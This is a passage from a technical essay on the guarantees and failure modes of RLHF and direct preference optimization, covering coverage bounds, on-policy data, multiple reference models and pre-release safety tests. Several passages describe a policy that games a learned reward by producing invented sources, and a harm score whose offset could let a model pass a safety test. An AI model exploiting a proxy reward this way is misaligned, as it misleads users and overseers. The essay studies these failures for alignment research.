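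In the example, changing the probabilities in proportion to how far each learned reward is from its average, until χ² = 1, gives 71, 20 and 10 percent. The intended reward rises by 0.06 to 0.807, and the bound guarantees 0.03 of that gain. But to know r, the developer needs intended rewards for a sample of the reference model's responses. A sample of 50 has a 61 percent chance of containing no invented source, in which case the correlation in the sample would be exactly 1 and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

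### What direct preference optimization assumes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It rearranges the closed-form solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, and then trains the policy on the logged pairs by minimizing the average of

−ln σ( β ln[ π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β ln[ π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] ),

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. Unlike RLHF, it generates no new responses during training.

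For a given prompt, this loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the logged responses. If the dataset compares only helpful and vague responses, a policy that gives the three responses 60, 30 and 10 percent has the same loss as one that gives them 6, 3 and 91 percent, although their average intended rewards are 0.75 and 0.075. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that DPO's solution can be arbitrary on responses that the data-collecting policy does not cover, and that the original DPO paper leaves out how that policy generated the responses. In practice, the result is less arbitrary because training starts from the reference model and similar responses share parameters, but the loss does not rule out the second policy.

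Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy is more than C times as likely as the reference model to produce any given response. Their bound on DPO's shortfall from the best policy is proportional to C. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the reference model gives the least likely of them a probability of at most about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰. Another policy could produce that response every time, so C is at least about 10⁴⁷⁰ and the bound is too large to be useful. RLHF with a bounded reward model needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, but the coverage constant for those policies can also be very large.

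In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 26.0 to 28.4 percent but lowered its average score on the MT-Bench benchmark from 8.10 to 7.75. Whether DPO improved on its reference model therefore depended on the benchmark. With an added KL penalty on freshly generated responses, the win rate was 30.7 percent and the MT-Bench average was 8.09, almost matching the original model's score.

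Even with good coverage, DPO can produce a policy worse than the base policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a policy that has three responses but only one adjustable parameter, so it cannot represent every set of preferences. When some pairs of responses had more comparisons than others, DPO ranked the responses wrongly and lowered the average reward below the base policy's. When each pair had ten comparisons, DPO improved on the base policy.

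When annotators disagree, the mix of responses in the dataset also affects the result, even with complete coverage and unlimited data, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). DPO then ranks each response by how often it beats the alternatives in the dataset. In an example based on a survey about buying electric vehicles, changing the distribution of alternatives by 20 percentage points changed the top-ranked answer.

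### The model's own responses or another model's

Collecting preferences on the model's own responses would restore the classical assumption that the baseline produced the data. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also gives better results. They trained three models with DPO, either on responses from UltraFeedback or on the model's own responses to prompts from the same dataset. The same preference model, PairRM, labeled both sets. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length.

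| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback responses | Own responses | UltraFeedback, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from UltraFeedback's. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own responses. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs diverse responses and later benefits more from high-quality ones, which for a trained model are often its own. This would explain why Zephyr did best when trained on UltraFeedback first and then on its own responses.

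*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar split. Mistral-Base learned more from responses by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did better with their own. A weak model's responses may all be poor, and training it to prefer the better of two poor responses teaches it little.

These experiments measure average improvement, not safety. Developers can also combine a model's own responses with those of other models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating a batch of responses from the current model before training and mixing it with an existing dataset, so developers don't have to consult annotators throughout training.

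### Several known reference models

A developer may also want to stay close to several models with different strengths. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) penalizes the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ), where πᵢ is the i-th reference model and the weights sum to 1. Because a weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the earlier solution still applies, with π_ref now equal to the normalized geometric mean

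π_geo(y | x) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(y | x)^(wᵢ) / F(x),

where F(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The paper also solves the problem for the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies to give Σᵢ wᵢ KL(πᵢ ‖ π). The combined reference is then the ordinary weighted average π_avg, and the solution is

π(y | x) = β π_avg(y | x) / ( Z̃(x) − r(x, y) ).

The developer has to find the number Z̃(x) that makes these probabilities sum to 1. The two combinations give different results when the models disagree, as this example with equal weights shows.

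| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Vague | 10% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Invented source | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |

The geometric mean excludes any response that one of the models never gives. Here that removes the invented source, but it can also remove good answers. Suppose each model gives a different good answer half the time and the same bad answer the other half. The geometric mean then always gives the bad answer, so a policy that stays close to it can be worse than both models. Averaging the models' probabilities instead gives a policy whose performance is exactly the mean of theirs, like the pooled policy in the clinic.

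For the geometric mean, the paper bounds the shortfall from the policy that the true reward would produce, with the KL penalty included in the score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

128 C R² e^(4R) ln(K/δ) / (βn),

where n is the number of comparisons, R the largest reward, K the number of candidate reward functions and C the coverage constant. With β = C = R = 1, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, limiting the shortfall to 0.1 takes about 690,000 comparisons. If rewards can reach 5, it takes about 150 trillion.

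If the score counts only the reward, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. For the forward divergence, the shortfall shrinks at this rate whether or not the score includes the penalty, but the reward-only result sets β = 1/n. The penalty therefore vanishes as the dataset grows, and the rate holds only if the coverage constant stays bounded as the policy moves further from the baseline.

None of this helps a developer whose dataset comes from unknown models. The paper's algorithms compute the combined reference from the known models, sample both responses from it and then collect the labels, so a single known policy again produces all the data. Sampling from the average is easy, because the algorithm can pick a model at random for each response, but normalizing the geometric mean requires a sum over all possible responses. A developer who doesn't know the source models can't compute either combination.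 The developer also can't estimate a pooled policy by counting, as the clinic did, because a long response almost never occurs twice. The developer would have to train another model to imitate the dataset, which introduces the errors of cloning.

### Which reward a guarantee covers

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) comes close to the classical criterion. It considers policies that sample several responses from a base model and keep the one with the highest score. With probability at least 1 − δ, its theorem bounds how far the new policy can fall below any such policy that the dataset covers. If the score is constant, such a policy is the base model itself, so the theorem would then bound the loss relative to the base model. The guarantee concerns the reward behind the annotators' choices and assumes that the class of reward models contains that reward. Relative pessimism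 suits preference data because the unknown level of the reward cancels when a method compares two policies on the same prompt.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classical situation, with data from one safe policy whose probabilities are known. Its method limits the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the safe policy's, and uses the data to choose the limit. In the three-response example, we can limit each response's probability under the β = 1 policy to twice its reference probability and then rescale. This reduces invented sources from 41 to 3 percent and raises the intended reward to 0.787, above the reference policy's. The theorem guarantees that the expected loss, such as the expected share of false claims, stays below a level the user sets. This guarantee holds on average over possible datasets, not with probability 1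 − δ, and it does not ensure a higher reward.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the pre-release test to language models. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm (they call the harm score the "cost"). They release a candidate only if a t-test on held-out prompts puts its expected harm score below a limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, this procedure does not release a model whose expected harm score exceeds the limit, assuming that average harm scores are normally distributed and that the prompts do not change after release. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, no model exceeded the limit, which is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence.

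The guarantee limits the new model's cost without comparing it to the reference model's, and the limit has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, so subtracting 10 from every cost would leave the training loss unchanged but make the test much easier to pass. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, avoided this with extra loss terms that raise the cost of harmful responses and lower the cost of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave them out. The problem seems to be real, since Banerjee and colleagues found that ten identically trained reward models disagreed much more about the score of a preferred response than about the difference between its score and the rejected response's.

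A developer can avoid this problem by scoring the new model and the reference on the same prompts and testing the average difference. Unlike the clinic, the developer can run both policies before release, so importance weights aren't needed. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 2,400 new prompts are enough to satisfy the safety criterion with ζ = δ = 0.05, provided that the new model scores at least as well as the reference on average. This guarantee covers only the reward used for scoring. The β = 1 policy from the first example would pass easily on the learned reward, averaging 2.5 against the reference's 0.8. To detect its lower intended reward, the developer would need raters who check the sources.
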